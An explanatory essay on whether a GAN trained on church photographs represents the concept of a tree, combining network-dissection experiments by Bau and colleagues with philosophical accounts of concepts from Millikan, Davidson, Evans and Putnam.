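# Does an Image Generator Know What a Tree Is? How to Test for a Concept in a Generative Model

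## The question and the kind of model it is asked about

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples to produce new samples resembling them. The models discussed here produce images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined one trained only on photographs of church exteriors. It draws churches that don't exist, many with trees beside them, although its training photographs had no captions or outlines to identify trees.

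People did help choose those photographs, and so helped decide what counts as a picture of a church. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *LSUN*, gathered them by searching Google Images for the name of a type of scene together with one of 696 adjectives, such as "sunny" or "desolate". Paid workers then marked whether a small share of the results showed that type of scene, and a classifier trained on their answers sorted most of the rest. The labels described each picture as a whole, and nobody labelled the trees. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 126,227 training pictures in the church category. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give 1.26 million, which looks like a tenfold error.

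In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses about what happens inside such a network. Objects might emerge "as pure pixel patterns without any explicit representation". In that case, the network would have learned enough about which colours and textures border on which to produce something that people see as a tree, but no part of it would correspond to trees in particular. Alternatively, the network might contain internal variables that correspond to the objects people see, such as a quantity that rises wherever a tree is going to be, whatever the tree's shape or colour. If such variables exist, a further question is whether they cause the trees or only correlate with them.

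On its project web page, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives a plainer version of the question, which is whether a computer composes a scene out of objects it knows or memorizes an image and replays one just like it. This is a different contrast, because a network could produce pictures quite unlike anything in its training set and still have no variable for trees. Evidence against memorization therefore doesn't show by itself that the network represents objects.

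### How a GAN learns to draw

The church network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Two networks learn side by side. The generator takes a list of random numbers and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or one of the generator's, and puts out a single number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them: one step adjusts the discriminator so that its estimates improve, and the next adjusts the generator so that they get worse. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Written out, with *G* for the generator, *D* for the discriminator, *x* for a real photograph and *z* for the random numbers, the contest is

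$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, given unlimited capacity, this contest has a single optimum, at which the generated images have the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half. Real networks have limited capacity, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

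The formula has no term for trees. A tree hanging in mid-air raises the generator's loss only if the discriminator has learned to respond to that kind of fault, and any internal organization that produces the right images scores equally well. The training procedure is therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

Training the generator through the discriminator makes crude copying less likely. The generator never receives a photograph, and its weights change only in response to signals that pass back through the discriminator, so training does not copy pieces of photographs directly into them. Goodfellow and colleagues count this as an advantage. It does not prove that the generator isn't copying, since a generator that reproduced exactly the training photographs, in the right proportions, would also keep the discriminator's output at one half. The usual check is to compare generated images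 with the training pictures they most resemble, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

The church pictures come from a Progressive GAN, a design that Karras, Aila and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Both networks start with images of 4 by 4 pixels and gain layers during training, so the generator learns the large-scale structure of a scene before the detail. The team mostly used a later variant of the objective, which measures the gap between real and generated images differently but keeps the contest between the networks. The discriminator is discarded after training. Karras and colleagues wrote that the "semantic sensibility" of their images left a lot to be desired, and gave as an example the constraint that some objects are straight and not curved.

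### From 512 numbers to a picture

After training, the generator is a fixed function that takes 512 random numbers and returns an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The same numbers always give the same image. The function computes the image in 15 layers, which Bau and colleagues describe as follows (the last column is calculated by division):

| Layers | Units per layer | Size of each unit's map | Pixels of the final image per cell |
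|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 64 × 64 |
| 3–4 | 512 | 8 × 8 | 32 × 32 |
| 5–6 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 |
| 7–8 | 256 | 32 × 32 | 8 × 8 |
| 9–10 | 128 | 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 |
| 11–12 | 64 | 128 × 128 | 2 × 2 |
| 13–14 | 32 | 256 × 256 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 256 × 256 | 1 |

A unit is one channel of one layer. Its activity forms a map, a grid of numbers over the scene that is coarse in early layers and fine in late ones. To compute each cell, a unit typically takes the values of all the previous layer's units in the 3 by 3 cells around the same place, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. The network then divides negative sums by five and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights are the same in every cell, so a unit performs the same computation everywhere in the picture. The grid doubles in height and width after every second layer, until the last layer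 combines its inputs into three colours.

At layer 4, the network represents the whole future picture as 512 maps of 8 by 8 cells, or about 33,000 numbers. Bau and colleagues looked for tree units in this layer of the church network. If the layer has a variable for trees, one or more units should have high values in the upper left of their maps whenever a tree is about to appear in the upper left of the picture.

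An image classifier receives a finished picture, so its units can be described as detecting things in that picture. Bau and colleagues also studied a classifier, one that sorts photographs by type of scene, and found a unit with high values over airplanes. A simple threshold on that unit distinguished photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In a generator, the units are computed before the picture exists. When a unit associated with lamp shades has a high value, there is no lamp shade to detect yet, and the unit is part of the computation that will draw it. The only network in a GAN that receives finished pictures is the discriminator. Bau and colleagues chose not to study it because it has to capture only the difference between real and generated images, whereas the generator has to hold everything needed to make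 them.

Looking for tree units therefore means comparing a unit's map with an image that comes later, and someone has to mark the trees in that image. Doing this by hand for thousands of generated images is too much work, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which has learned from human labels to mark which pixels belong to which kind of object. Theirs recognizes 335 classes of object, along with parts, materials and colours. The human idea of a tree enters the experiment through this network, which the generator has no access to. Saying that a unit "matches trees" strictly means only that it matches what the segmentation network marks as trees.

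The standard measure of how well the segmentation network marks objects is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Against human labels, the network averages only 23.4 percent on objects, though that is a mean over hundreds of classes and the figure for trees alone may differ a good deal. The network does worse on badly drawn images. With an older GAN for bedrooms, Bau and colleagues found that it marked sky, ground and buildings indoors. It did well on the better images of a Progressive GAN. Of 154 units in a living-room generator that got a confident label this way, human raters judged the label accurate for 149. These results are reassuring for common objects in realistic images, but they do not justify trusting the labels on strange ones, which is a problem for any experiment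 that deliberately makes the images strange.

### What has replaced the GAN

Most of the images that people now generate come from diffusion models, which build an image gradually, and few come from GANs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed training photographs with random noise at a thousand different levels, from barely visible to total, and trained a network to predict the noise in each mixture. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts, a thousand times. On LSUN photographs, including those of churches, the results were about as good as those of the Progressive GAN. Later versions need fewer steps (tens to hundreds, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026)) and soon surpassed GANs in quality and diversity. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified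 Multimodal Models* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant approach to making images from text, and describes a newer family, unified multimodal models, in which a single architecture both interprets and produces images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) surveys current hybrid systems, in which a model of the kind used for language determines what to draw and a diffusion model renders the pixels.

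The question about trees is harder to answer for these models. After the first step, a diffusion model works on a half-made picture, so a unit inside it may be detecting a tree that has begun to appear and helping to draw it at the same time. A model that takes text prompts has also learned from captioned pictures, and many of the captions contain the word "tree", so it was given the word during training. The church GAN takes no prompt, makes each picture in a single pass, and was trained on one kind of scene. It is old and modest by current standards, but nobody has posed the question more exactly about a newer system, and tests that work on it can be applied to other models with care.

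### Three things "know" can mean

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, open with the question "What does a GAN know?" A caption in MIT Technology Review's *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019) says that the GAN "knows not to paint any doors in the sky", and in the same article Bau speaks of GANs learning concepts much like those people have put into words. This way of talking mixes up at least three different claims.

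One reading of the question is that it asks whether the network holds information about trees. It does, but this tells us very little. The later layers make the picture only from the numbers at layer 4, so those numbers determine whether the picture will contain a tree. Bau and colleagues therefore treat the presence of the information as certain and ask how it is encoded. The 512 random numbers at the start also hold this information, and so does an image file on a disk, though nobody would say the file knows what a tree is. An explicit encoding would be worth finding. Bau and colleagues mean by this that the units of a layer divide into a set on which the drawing of trees mainly depends and a remainder that makes little difference to it.

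A stronger claim is that the network has a concept of a tree, meaning that it treats trees as one class of thing even though they look different, and as a different class from grass or ivy. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about exactly what this requires. An explicit variable would be evidence of a concept but not proof, because the variable might represent leafy green texture instead of trees.

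Another kind of knowledge is knowing that something is so, for instance that trees grow out of the ground or that doors do not hang in the sky. Such knowledge has to be true, and it requires the concepts involved; one cannot know that trees grow out of the ground without some idea of a tree. The caption about doors makes a claim of this kind, based on the observation that when researchers force door units to a high value at a spot in the sky, usually no door appears. That might reflect something like knowledge about doors. It might also be that the later layers never learned to turn that combination of values into anything, which would require no knowledge about doors. Whether an image generator knows what a tree is depends mostly on whether it has the concept, since holding information is too easy to be interesting and knowing that something is so already requires the concept.

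We first need an account of what having the concept of a tree would involve, because without one no test can count for or against the model having it. The tests then start where Bau and colleagues started, by finding the units that correlate with trees and switching them off. Doing this made trees shrink or disappear, so it is urgent to ask whether the units correlate with trees or only with green texture. Later tests examine where the model will and will not put things, whether it has any information beyond what a photograph shows, and whether its internal states are useful for any task besides drawing. We need those results before we can ask what the tree units are about and what it would take for one of them to be wrong.

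## What would count as having the concept of a tree

Two people can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it understands anything. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of past observations and returns the recorded distance. EQUATION computes the distance from the law of falling bodies, $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. Because the formula ignores air friction, EQUATION gets 76 percent of the answers right on one test, while LOOK-UP gets 83 percent. A scientist who thinks that understanding consists in good performance will rank LOOK-UP higher, but one who thinks that performance is only evidence of something inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

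The same dispute arises with the church generator. If it draws convincing trees, some people will be satisfied at once and others will want to know what produces them. Anyone judging the claim must choose a standard before seeing the results, because philosophers and psychologists have proposed so many standards that almost any result will meet one.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts gives the main options as mental representations, abilities and Fregean senses (abstract ways of thinking of a thing, named after the logician Gottlob Frege). If concepts are representations, it makes sense to search a network for units that represent trees, whereas the ability view calls for testing what the network can do. Senses are abstract, so they can't be found by searching a network, and anyone who takes concepts to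 be senses still has to explain what it would take for a network to grasp one.

### Information in a usable form

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth imagines simulating human beings molecule by molecule, then extends the argument to trees. Such a simulation of a forest would predict how the branches sway in a storm and where the leaves land, so in one sense it would contain everything about trees. But it would consist of facts about molecules, and nothing in it would mark where a tree stops and the soil begins. Anyone counting the trees would need a rule for identifying them from the molecules. Wentworth concludes that the power to predict is not enough to pick out trees. He contrasts the simulation with trained neural networks in which a single unit, or a direction in the space of a few units' values, responds to trees. He attributes this to "tree"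 being a natural abstraction, a summary of what matters about a thing at a distance.

For the church generator, one can make this standard exact. Let $h_1(p), \dots, h_{512}(p)$ be the values of the 512 units of layer 4 at one cell *p* of the grid. The information about trees is in a usable form if some fixed set of weights *w* and some threshold *t* make the following true in just those cells where a tree is going to appear:

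$$w_1h_1(p) + w_2h_2(p) + \dots + w_{512}h_{512}(p) > t$$

A single tree unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. In practice the match will be imperfect, so researchers have to decide how close it must be.

The rule should be something as simple as a weighted sum. Otherwise, one could run the remaining eleven layers, pass the finished picture to a segmentation network, and conclude that layer 4 contains trees. This procedure would work about equally well whether or not layer 4 had a variable for trees, so its success wouldn't show how that layer is organized.

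Containing usable information about trees is a weak requirement, since an image file named "tree" meets it. At a minimum, the information must also affect what the system does. This is why researchers who find a unit that matches trees also change its value and check whether the trees in the generated images change. Even then, the same weights would fit leafy green texture if it always occurred with trees.

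### Sorting trees from other things

Much of the psychology of concepts has treated a concept as whatever lets a person sort things into a class. On the oldest version of this view, the person has a definition that lists features every member of the class has and nothing else does. Nobody has found such a list for trees. Most palms do not branch, larches drop their needles in winter, and a bonsai may be shorter than a rose bush. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, notes that "tree" is clearly true of some things and clearly false of others, with many borderline cases between them, and that the line between the clear and borderline cases is itself fuzzy.

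Prototype theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis in the 1970s, replaces the definition with a summary of what members of the class are usually like. A thing counts as a tree if it is more similar to the summary for trees than to the summaries for other classes, so an oak is a better example of a tree than a palm is. Exemplar theory does without the summary. In the version that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published in 1978, people compare a new thing with the examples they remember. Its similarity *s* to a remembered example starts at 1 and shrinks by some factor for every feature in which they differ. The probability that a person calls the new thing a tree is then

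$$P(\text{tree}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{trees}} s}{\sum_{\text{trees}} s + \sum_{\text{non-trees}} s}$$

where the sums run over the remembered trees and the remembered non-trees.

A made-up case shows how the theories can differ. Someone remembers three oaks and one palm as trees and four ferns as non-trees, and notices only whether a plant branches, has fronds and is tall. They then see another palm. It differs from the typical tree in two features and from the typical fern only in height, so if they compare it with a summary of each category, they classify it as a fern. If they instead compare it with each remembered plant, starting from a similarity of 1 and multiplying by 0.2 for each difference, the remembered palm contributes 1, each oak 0.04 and each fern 0.2. The totals are 1.12 for trees and 0.8 for ferns, which gives a 58 percent chance that they call it a tree.

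A memory full of correctly labeled examples, as in the exemplar theory, can sort trees quite well without having any variable for trees in general. Good sorting therefore does not show that a network has such a variable.

To test a system by this standard, researchers would give it new pictures, including unusual trees and things that resemble trees, such as hedges and ivy-covered walls. They can't test the church generator this way because it doesn't accept pictures. The nearest equivalent is to check whether the units that are active where it draws broad-leaved trees are also active where it draws conifers, and inactive where it draws grass.

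One problem with sorting as a test is that a proxy may be enough to pass it. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain trees, and psychologists disagree about what the birds have learned. A more fundamental problem is that if a concept covered exactly the things a person is inclined to apply it to, nobody could ever misapply it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, presses this point against the linguist George Lakoff. Lakoff had argued that because two-year-olds call lions and tigers "kitty," their category differs from the adult one. Millikan asks how he knows that the children don't simply believe that lions are kitties grown big. Her own mother, at three, once mistook her newly beardless father for "Uncle Albert" and would not be corrected, but it hardly follows that the name, as she used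 it, also referred to her father.

### Recognizing the same kind again

Millikan proposes that our most basic concepts are of what she calls substances: individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk, and real kinds such as mice. Something is a substance if a person can learn from one encounter with it what to expect in the next, and not by coincidence. Someone who finds out that one cat eats fish can expect other cats to eat fish too. Red squares are not a substance, because there is nothing to find out about them beyond what holds for red things or for squares.

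On Millikan's account, having a concept of a substance means being able to recognize it as the same thing again, so that everything one learns about it is stored together. Her example is a hungry person who knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. If the person's mental symbol for yogurt is a heart in one fact and a diamond in the other, the person will not connect the two facts and will stay hungry.

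Recognition is both useful and difficult because most of a thing's properties are hidden most of the time. It is useful to remember that sugar is sweet, for example, because you can't perceive its sweetness until you taste it. But hidden properties are not much help in recognizing a thing, so a learner has to collect many signs of it, all of them fallible. For trees, this means the learner must recognize a bare oak in January and a green one in June as the same sort of thing, and use what it has learned from one to form expectations about the other.

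This is more than sorting, since a sorter can label both oaks "tree" and do nothing further with the label. Millikan's standard is easier to meet in another respect, because a learner who does this badly still has the same concept, just as someone who has half learned to ride a bicycle has not learned some other skill. Millikan grants such concepts to infants who cannot yet speak, and to any animal that gathers practical knowledge about particular things over time. But she adds that the learner needs some grasp of what there is to find out about a thing, such as that one can ask how tall Mama is but not how tall gold is.

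Trees may not be a real kind, because they do not form a single family. Oaks are alike largely because they descend from other oaks, but plants have evolved into trees many times, and palms are more closely related to grasses than to oaks. Millikan does not require common descent or a shared essence, as long as something explains why the members of a kind are alike. For trees, that may be competition for light, which favours any plant that can hold its leaves above its neighbours. The place of trees in everyday thinking also fits her account. In experiments published in 1976, Rosch and colleagues found that "tree" was a basic-level category for their American subjects, the level at which people most readily recognize things, although the researchers had expected this of "oak" and "maple". So "tree" seems to qualify as a kind on Millikan's account, but it supports fewer predictions than "oak"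 does.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected to a different part of the account, Millikan's claim that all these concepts have the same structure. In *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), he argued that even infants distinguish objects from stuffs, and a kind such as mice from an individual such as Mama. Millikan replied to her critics in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* that her claim, rightly understood, is compatible with the evidence about infants. The account of what it takes to have the concept of a tree stays much the same whichever of them is right.

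Her tolerance of error is a more serious difficulty for a tester. If mistakes never change what a concept is of, then a network that draws ivy wherever a tree should be might have the concept of a tree and apply it badly, or it might have a concept of leafy things and apply that well. Recognition tests cannot distinguish these possibilities without some theory of what an internal state is about.

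Still, the account suggests a good experiment, which is to teach a generator something new about trees with one appearance and see whether it carries over to trees with another. A finished generator's weights don't change as it makes pictures, so researchers would have to resume its training. They might add photographs of trees in full leaf with whitewashed trunks, then check whether the generator also starts to produce bare winter trees with whitewashed trunks. If it did, they would still have to rule out that it had learned to add whitewash to anything upright and brown.

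### General beliefs about trees

The philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, runs on to the oak, scratches at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak, and would almost certainly be right.

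Donald Davidson doubted this in *Rational Animals* (1982). He supposes that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it's hard to see what would show whether the dog believes one or both. Davidson argues that even if we say only that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it, the dog must still think of the oak in some way, and he asks whether the dog can think of it as a tree.

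Donald Davidson argues that a dog can't believe that something is a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, so no single one of these beliefs is essential. But without a good many of them, most of them true, he sees no reason to say that a belief is about a tree, let alone an oak.

Davidson then makes the much stronger claim that a creature must have the concept of a belief to have any beliefs. He argues that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, which involves noticing that what one believed was false. He also argues that having the concept of a belief requires language. If his argument succeeds, dogs and infants have no beliefs, though he concedes that several of its steps are open to question.

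Many philosophers reject the argument because of that result, which would mean that a one-year-old who reaches for her cup believes nothing about the cup. *Davidson on believers*, an essay on the cognition of creatures without language, uses evidence from developmental and comparative psychology to argue that Davidson's argument is unsound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives two other replies. David Armstrong held that when people say what a dog believes, they usually mean only to pick out the cat and the tree, and remain neutral about how the dog thinks of them. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the idea that a belief depends on the beliefs around it. No two people share all their background beliefs about trees, so if those beliefs fixed what a thought is about, no two people could think about the same thing. Shea makes a related point in *Commentary on Ruth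 Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, that people with very different conceptions can be thinking about exactly the same kind.

Fodor and Lepore's reply is strong against anyone who demands a complete match of beliefs. It is weaker against Davidson's remarks about trees, because he requires many beliefs but no particular set. A tester can keep that requirement and drop the requirement of language, which would otherwise settle the church generator's case without an experiment. Another obstacle is that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs at all, as Chen and colleagues note. They suggest that belief-based accounts of understanding could also admit other representations with similar causal or explanatory content.

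The test, then, is whether a system connects trees with growth, soil, water and fire. One can ask a model that takes prompts for a tree a week after a fire, or for a potted tree that nobody has watered since spring. The church generator takes no prompts, and few photographs of churches show a tree burning, so it would probably fail on most of Davidson's list. It does put its trees in the ground, but that may be only because people photograph trees where they grow. Another of Davidson's examples shows how such behaviour can mislead. An onlooker who knows nothing of engineering may have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile's path than that the missile wants to destroy an aeroplane. The onlooker would be justified in believing this but still wrong, because only the people who built the missile wanted that.

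### Combining the concept with others

Someone who can think that the oak is tall and that the church is on fire can also think that the oak is on fire. Gareth Evans stated this as a general condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If a person can think that *a* is *F*, then they can also think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* of which they have a conception, and that *b* is *F*, for any other object *b*. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense. He based the constraint on the view that thoughts have parts. Thinking that the oak is tall uses two separate abilities, one for thinking about the oak and one for thinking about being tall, and a person who has both can use each in other thoughts.

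Twenty kinds of object and 30 properties make 600 combinations. A system that stores each combination separately needs 600 entries, while one that stores the parts needs only 50 and a way to combine them. A tester can find out which kind of system a model is by leaving some combinations out of the training data and then asking for them. A model that stores the parts should be able to draw a blue tree if it was trained on green trees and blue cars but never on a blue tree.

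Satisfying Evans's generality constraint is clearly not enough for having a concept, since a few lines of code can pair every noun in a dictionary with every adjective without any connection to trees. The constraint may also be too strict as a necessary condition. An animal might recognize trees, climb them and remember where they stand, yet be unable to combine what it knows about trees with what it knows about its rivals. Evans applied the constraint only to thought, and he held that perception carries information in a form that need not satisfy it. A defender of the church generator could therefore say that the generator has something more like perception than thought, but would then be conceding that it lacks concepts in Evans's sense.

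People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment, depending on whether they test for recombination or for general beliefs. When researchers force the door units on in the sky, usually no door appears. Someone who follows Davidson may count this in the network's favour, as a sign that it connects doors with walls. To someone who follows Evans, it looks like a failure, because a person who has the concepts of a door and of the sky can imagine a door in the sky while knowing that there are none. Anyone who hasn't chosen between these standards beforehand can interpret the result either way.

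### Looking past appearances

In the 1980s, the psychologist Frank Keil told children a story about doctors who operated on a raccoon. The doctors shaved off some of its fur, dyed the rest black, gave it a white stripe down its back and sewed in a bag of smelly stuff. Keil showed the children a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and asked which animal it was. Most of the youngest children, at about five, said it was now a skunk, but most of those aged nine or so said it was still a raccoon, he reported in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). When the story was about a coffeepot that someone had turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it was now a bird feeder.

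Even the youngest children sometimes judged by more than looks. When doctors in a story made a porcupine look like a cactus, the five-year-olds tended to insist that it was still a porcupine. They seem to have known that an animal can't become a plant, though they hadn't yet worked out what keeps one animal from becoming another. Millikan summarizes this research as showing that children first rely on surface features, then form rudimentary theories, and later better ones, about the causes that hold a kind together.

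On this standard, having the concept of a tree means understanding that trees have an underlying nature distinct from their appearance. A plastic fir in a shopping centre looks more like a typical tree than a leafless stump with one green shoot, but only the stump is alive. The obvious test is to change either a thing's appearance or its nature while keeping the other the same, and see which change affects the judgement of whether it is a tree.

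Image models pose a special problem because a generator trained on photographs of churches has learned about trees only from their appearance. A photograph of a good enough plastic tree would be identical to one of a real tree, so no system could tell them apart. A tester has to look for the consequences of being alive that appear over time or beneath the surface, for instance by prompting a model for the same tree ten years later or for a sawn-through trunk.

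The standard also implies that a five-year-old who thinks surgery can turn a raccoon into a skunk has no concept of a raccoon. That seems odd, because she can still recognize raccoons, remember that they raid dustbins and ask whether they bite. Millikan seems right that one must already be able to think of a thing to have a theory about it, and that this prior ability is the concept. Besides, trees in general have no single hidden nature of the kind that raccoons have, so failing a test for one might even reflect an accurate understanding of botany. Looking past appearances is better evidence of how much a system knows about trees than of whether it has the concept.

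### Relying on other people

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and by his own account his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. He nevertheless maintained that when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and that if he pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he was wrong. The word applied to elms because he belonged to a linguistic community in which some people can tell the trees apart, not because of anything in his mind.

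Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and his longer example is gold. Many people wear, buy or sell gold rings and care whether the metal is really gold, but only a few need to know how to test it. Everyone else relies on those few. To show that the difference in meaning between "elm" and "beech" doesn't come from anything in the speaker's mind, he imagines a planet just like Earth except that the two words are swapped. Putnam's molecule-for-molecule double there means beeches when he says "elm".

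Whether Putnam has the concept of an elm depends on what "concept" means. If a concept is what the speaker has in mind, he has a single concept for elms and beeches. If having the concept of an elm means being able to think and talk about elms in particular, he has it, even though he would fail any test that asked him to sort elms from beeches.

Reliance on experts gives only limited support to the claim that an image generator has the concept of a tree. The church generator has no words, so it has no community to rely on. A model trained on captions did learn from people who use "elm" correctly, but that alone doesn't show that its internal state for "elm" inherits their meaning, because relying on experts as Putnam does also involves accepting correction. If a forester tells him that the tree in front of him is a beech, he concludes that he was wrong about that tree and doesn't change what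 he means by "elm". A test would have to show something comparable, such as a model that keeps what it has learned about elms but stops applying it to a picture once someone has corrected the label.

This standard also suits elms better than trees. Putnam has at least a stereotype of elms, a stock description of the typical elm as a common deciduous tree. He can rely on foresters for the rest only because he already has some idea of a tree. Not all words depend on experts, and he names "chair" as one that does not. "Tree" is probably more like "chair" than like "elm", since hardly anyone needs a forester to find out whether something is a tree.

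### Choosing among the standards

The standards don't form a scale, so a system can meet a demanding one without meeting the easier ones. Putnam can think about elms even though he can't sort them from other trees. A phone app that identifies plants may sort elms far better than he does, yet contain nothing that connects elms with soil, growth or fire. Malcolm's dog may well recognize trees again by sight and smell, but it has none of the concepts that Davidson would grant to a speaker. The simulated forest would predict what happens when a tree burns better than any of them, but nothing in it picks out the tree.

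One response is to accept several standards. Stokhof's *On Travelling Concepts* (2025) defends a pluralist but not relativist view of concepts and uses it to discuss what "understanding" means for generative AI. Chen and colleagues also allow for several senses of understanding that can diverge. This seems right for trees, so the claim that "the network has the concept of a tree" is incomplete until the speaker names a standard.

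For judging an image generator, usable information alone is too weak a standard, while Davidson's language requirement and Putnam's reliance on experts rule out a network without words before it is tested. A modest version of Millikan's standard seems to be the best minimum. It requires the network to have a usable internal state that works for trees in all their appearances, but not equally well for grass or ivy. Beliefs, recombination and a sense of what lies beneath appearances then measure how far a network goes beyond that minimum.

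| Standard | What it requires | A test for an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | A simple internal variable for trees that affects the output | Find units that match trees, change their values and measure the effect on trees |
| Sorting | Telling trees from other things, including unfamiliar ones | Check whether the same units respond to odd trees and not to hedges or ivy |
| Recognizing the same kind again | Treating trees as one kind through changes of appearance, and carrying over what one has learned | Teach something new about leafy trees and look for it in bare ones |
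| General beliefs | Many true connections, for example with growth, soil, water and fire | Ask for trees after a fire or a drought |
| Recombination | Combining "tree" freely with other concepts | Keep combinations such as blue trees out of training, then ask for them |
| Underlying nature | Taking trees to be more than their looks | Ask for the same tree ten years later, or for its sawn trunk |
| Reliance on experts | Using the word as part of a community, and accepting correction | Correct a label and see whether the model changes its verdict on the picture or its idea of the kind |

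## Finding the units that draw trees and switching them off

The least demanding of these standards requires a simple internal variable that matches trees and affects whether the generator draws them. To test for such a variable, Bau and colleagues measured how closely each unit's map matched an object in the finished pictures. They then set the matching units to zero and measured how much of that object was left.

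### Matching a unit to an object

The matching procedure, network dissection, enlarges a unit's coarse map to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. The segmentation network marks the pixels that it labels as tree in the finished picture. The unit's score is the intersection over union of the two regions, taken over many generated pictures:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,\text{tree}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u \cap S_{\text{tree}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u \cup S_{\text{tree}}|}$$

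Here $A_u$ is the region where unit *u* exceeds its threshold, $S_{\text{tree}}$ is the region labelled as tree, the bars denote the number of pixels in a region, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The averages are taken before dividing, so pictures with large trees count for more than those with small ones.

Suppose that in one small picture the tree mask has 30 pixels, the unit's region has 25, and they overlap in 15. Together they cover 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 pixels, so the IoU is 15/40 = 0.375. IoU is a strict measure, and this value looks low even though the unit's region covers half of the tree and 60 percent of that region lies on the tree.

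The score also depends on the threshold, because the unit's region covers most of the picture if the threshold is too low and shrinks to a speck if it is too high. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and object. They used the value at which knowing whether a pixel lies in the unit's region gives the most information about whether it lies on the object, and they chose it on different images from those used for scoring. In their 2020 paper, they set each unit's threshold to keep the top 1 percent of its values over all pictures and positions.

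That second rule keeps scores low however well a unit matches trees. If trees cover 10 percent of pixels and the unit's region covers only 1 percent, the overlap can be at most a tenth of the tree area, so no unit can score above 0.1. A score of 0.05 would then be half the maximum, while under the 2018 rule it might indicate only a weak match.

### What the units match

The 2018 paper's best examples come from generators of indoor scenes. A unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and a unit in layer 4 of a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29, each measured over 1,000 images. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.34 share about half of their area. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because each cell in these layers corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the image. For example, a round treetop that just fits into a square of two by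 two cells fills only 79 percent of it.

The variety of the matched objects is more interesting than the score. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues saw nothing obvious that the regions shared except that they were tables. They also show a unit in layer 4 of the church generator that locates trees that look quite different from one another. We would expect this if the generator treats tables or trees as a class.

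Such units are most common in the middle of the network. In the first layer of the living-room generator, almost no units matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In a kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, layer 5 had the most units that matched objects or their parts, with 41 matching parts and only 19 matching whole objects.

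These units develop during training. Bau and colleagues examined a generator of bedroom images at successive stages of training and found that more and more of its units matched objects, and that the matches became closer.

An object rarely has just one unit. The dining-room generator had 31 units out of 512 in layer 3 for tables and their parts, and the living-room generator had 65 out of 512 in layer 4 for sofas. So the "tree unit" is one of a group, and it makes more sense to ask what the group does.

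These counts also depend on the thresholds for a match, which were low in 2018. A unit counted as matching an object if its IoU was above 0.05 and its region agreed with the object's mask on more than 75 percent of pixels. A unit with no connection to the object could meet both criteria. Suppose an object covers a tenth of all pixels and a unit's region covers a random tenth. They overlap on 1 percent of pixels and together cover 19 percent, which gives an IoU of 0.053, and they agree on 82 percent of pixels because most pixels lie in neither region.

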